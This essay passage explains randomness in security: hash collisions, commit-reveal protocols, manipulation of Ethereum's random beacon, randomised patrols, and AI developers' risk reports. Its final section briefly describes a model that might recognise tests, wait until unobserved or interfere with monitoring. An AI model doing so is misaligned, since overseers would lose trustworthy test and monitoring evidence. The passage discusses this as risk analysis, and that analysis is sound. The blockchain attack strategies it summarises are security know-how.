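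This works only if the secret affects which keys collide. In 2012 the cryptographers Jean-Philippe Aumasson and Daniel Bernstein, with a colleague, showed that for some popular formulas an attacker could find keys that collided whatever the secret was. Aumasson and Bernstein designed a replacement, SipHash, which the programming languages Python and Rust adopted.

Cryptographic generators protect random numbers in a similar way. They expand a secret starting value, often 256 bits, into a long sequence of bits. Nobody knows a practical way to predict the next bit better than by guessing without having the starting value. This protection fails if the starting value is predictable, as it was in Debian's software.

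People who don't trust each other can produce a random number together by committing first and revealing later. Each person picks a secret number and publishes a hash of the number combined with random padding. The hash hides the number and prevents the person from changing it later. After everyone has published a hash, they all reveal their numbers and combine them. The result is random if at least one person chose at random and everybody reveals.

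The last person to reveal can work out the result first and then refuse to reveal. If the group responds by drawing again, someone who wants a coin to land heads can get heads 75% of the time. The computer scientist Richard Cleve proved in 1986 that no protocol between two parties can completely remove this kind of advantage. *Commit-Reveal²* (2025) proposes randomising the order in which people reveal.

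### Ethereum's random beacon

The cryptocurrency network Ethereum has the same weakness, with about $80 billion at risk. Participants deposit money, called stake, for the chance to add blocks of transactions and collect rewards. For each round of 32 blocks, the network uses a shared random number to choose who adds each block, and each participant's chance of being chosen is proportional to their stake.

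Each block's creator changes that number by mixing in a digital signature. Only the creator can calculate the signature, and only one value is valid, so it works like a commitment. The creator can still leave the number unchanged by skipping the block and giving up its reward. Someone who holds the last k places in a round can therefore choose among 2^k random numbers for the next round.

A participant with 10% of the stake can expect to get 3.2 of the next 32 blocks. In one round out of ten, that participant also holds the last place and can compare the draw that results from publishing its block with the draw that results from skipping it. Skipping forfeits one reward, so it is worthwhile only if the other draw gives the participant at least two more blocks. On average, having this choice gains the participant about half a block every ten rounds, or 320 blocks, which adds about 0.17 percentage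 points to its share.

In *Optimal RANDAO Manipulation in Ethereum*, Alpturer and Weinberg (2024) calculated the best possible strategy, which also uses longer runs of places at the end of a round.

| Share of stake | Largest achievable share of blocks | Gain over honest behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 5.05% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 10.19% | 1.9% |
| 20% | 20.68% | 3.4% |
| 30% | 31.45% | 4.8% |

The scheme does well on these averages, but an attacker may care about one particular block, such as one that will contain a very valuable trade. Tapolcai, Ladóczki and Nagy (2025), in *RANDAO target slot attack analysis*, simulated attackers who start several rounds ahead, use each round's choices to keep good places for the next, and try to push other people's blocks out of the chain. Such an attacker gets a chosen block 65% of the time with 28% of the stake, and 99.5% of the time with 33%. The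 attacker with 28% can do this without losing any of its overall share of blocks, so the averages in the table would not reveal the attack.

The incentive also depends on what the blocks are worth. Alpturer, Hope and Weinberg (2026), in *RANDAO Manipulation in the Presence of MEV*, tested a hypothetical reward scheme that gives a bonus worth ten blocks to anyone who adds at least five in a row. The gain for a participant with 30% of the stake rose from 4.8% to about 10%. They note that profits from consecutive blocks are currently weak on Ethereum.

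Longer rounds reduce the gain from manipulation. A penalty for skipping blocks would also reduce it. Alpturer and colleagues suggest making the penalty heaviest at the end of a round, where skipping gives the most control. Small honest participants accidentally miss 1% to 2% of their blocks, and because these misses can happen anywhere in a round, this penalty would cost them less than a flat one.

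Other proposals limit the choice itself. In *Unpredictable RANDAO*, a committee jointly produces each contribution to the random number, and someone holding the last five places gets 6 options instead of 32. Landis and Bonneau (2025), in *Randomness beacons from financial data in the presence of an active attacker*, consider deriving random numbers from the share prices of 100 large US companies. They estimate that an attacker would need billions of dollars in capital and would lose millions while moving the prices. An attacker could still manipulate the prices, but the cost would deter anyone who stood to gain less.

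### Random patrols

Defenders can also use unpredictability, like the guard who rolled a die to choose a door. How much it helps depends on how often the attacker can see the guard. Suppose a single guard can stand at only one of two gates, and an attacker who finds a gate unguarded does 100 units of damage at the first or 60 at the second. If the guard always stands at the first gate, the attacker uses the second and does 60 units of damage.

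Now let the guard choose at random each night, standing at the first gate with probability q. The expected loss is 100 × (1 − q) if the attacker tries the first gate and 60 × q if the attacker tries the second. These are equal when

q = 100/160 = 62.5%,

and the expected loss is then 37.5 at either gate. Any other q makes one gate a better target.

An attacker who can see the randomly placed guard before choosing a gate does damage of 60 on 62.5% of nights and 100 on the rest. The average is 75, which is worse than the 60 from leaving the guard at the first gate. If the attacker can see the guard on a fraction v of nights, average damage under the random patrol is 37.5 × (1 + v), which is lower than under the fixed post only when v is below 60%. A guard who follows a regular pattern, with five nights in eight at the first gate, has the right proportions but is as easy to predict as one who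 never moves.

In 2007 Los Angeles International Airport began using software based on this kind of calculation to randomise its vehicle checkpoints and dog patrols. The software still relied on estimates of how much attackers valued each target.

### Risk reports from AI developers

Anthropic's reports on its own models sort the risks partly by who would cause the harm. In 2025, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* described separate safeguards against two kinds of attackers, those who misuse a model and those who try to steal its weights. The company's pilot report on sabotage risk from the same year covered harm that starts with the model's own behaviour.

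For theft, the company's policy now uses levels of attacker, much like IEC 62443. RAND, a US research organisation, defines five security levels for model weights, based on attackers ranging from amateurs to the most capable states conducting top-priority operations. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the 2026 version of the policy names level 4. It also requires protection against insiders and recommends that the whole industry protect against them too, even if the insider is the chief executive.

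Harm from a model's own behaviour could be either an accident or an attack. If a model deletes the wrong files because it misunderstood an instruction, that is an accident, and its past error rate is a reasonable guide to how often that will happen. But a model that works towards a harmful outcome fits the definition of an attacker. It might recognise tests, wait until nobody is checking, or interfere with the monitoring, so test results, the timing of harm and monitoring data are all variables it could manipulate. The two cases need different evidence, even if an analysis groups them under one heading for convenience.

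An accident can also weaken a defence against attackers. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentator's reading of the company's second such report, says that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier that screens conversations for dangerous requests. Because of the gap, the company retroactively raised its assessment of the risk from already known chemical and biological weapons. The classifier's average failure rate would understate the problem, because someone who tried once a month would have had about eleven chances during the gap.

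The same report raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Misalignment here means a model acting on aims its developers didn't intend. The ratings are overall judgements, not annual probabilities. They combine what the models can do, what they are inclined to do and how well the safeguards work, so a reader can't tell from the rating alone which of these it depends on.

Outside reviewers can help with that. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2026) that took effect in July has rules for choosing reviewers and giving them access. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had already reviewed an unredacted copy of the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6. It later reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's first full risk report. METR published a second version of each review to cover changes that Anthropic planned to make to the reports.

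*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI policy research institute GovAI, welcomes the risk reports as a gain in transparency but notes that they still rely largely on what the company says about itself. This reliance matters more for attacks than for accidents, because outsiders can sometimes count accidents themselves, but checking a claim about resistance to attack requires that someone independent be allowed to attempt an attack.
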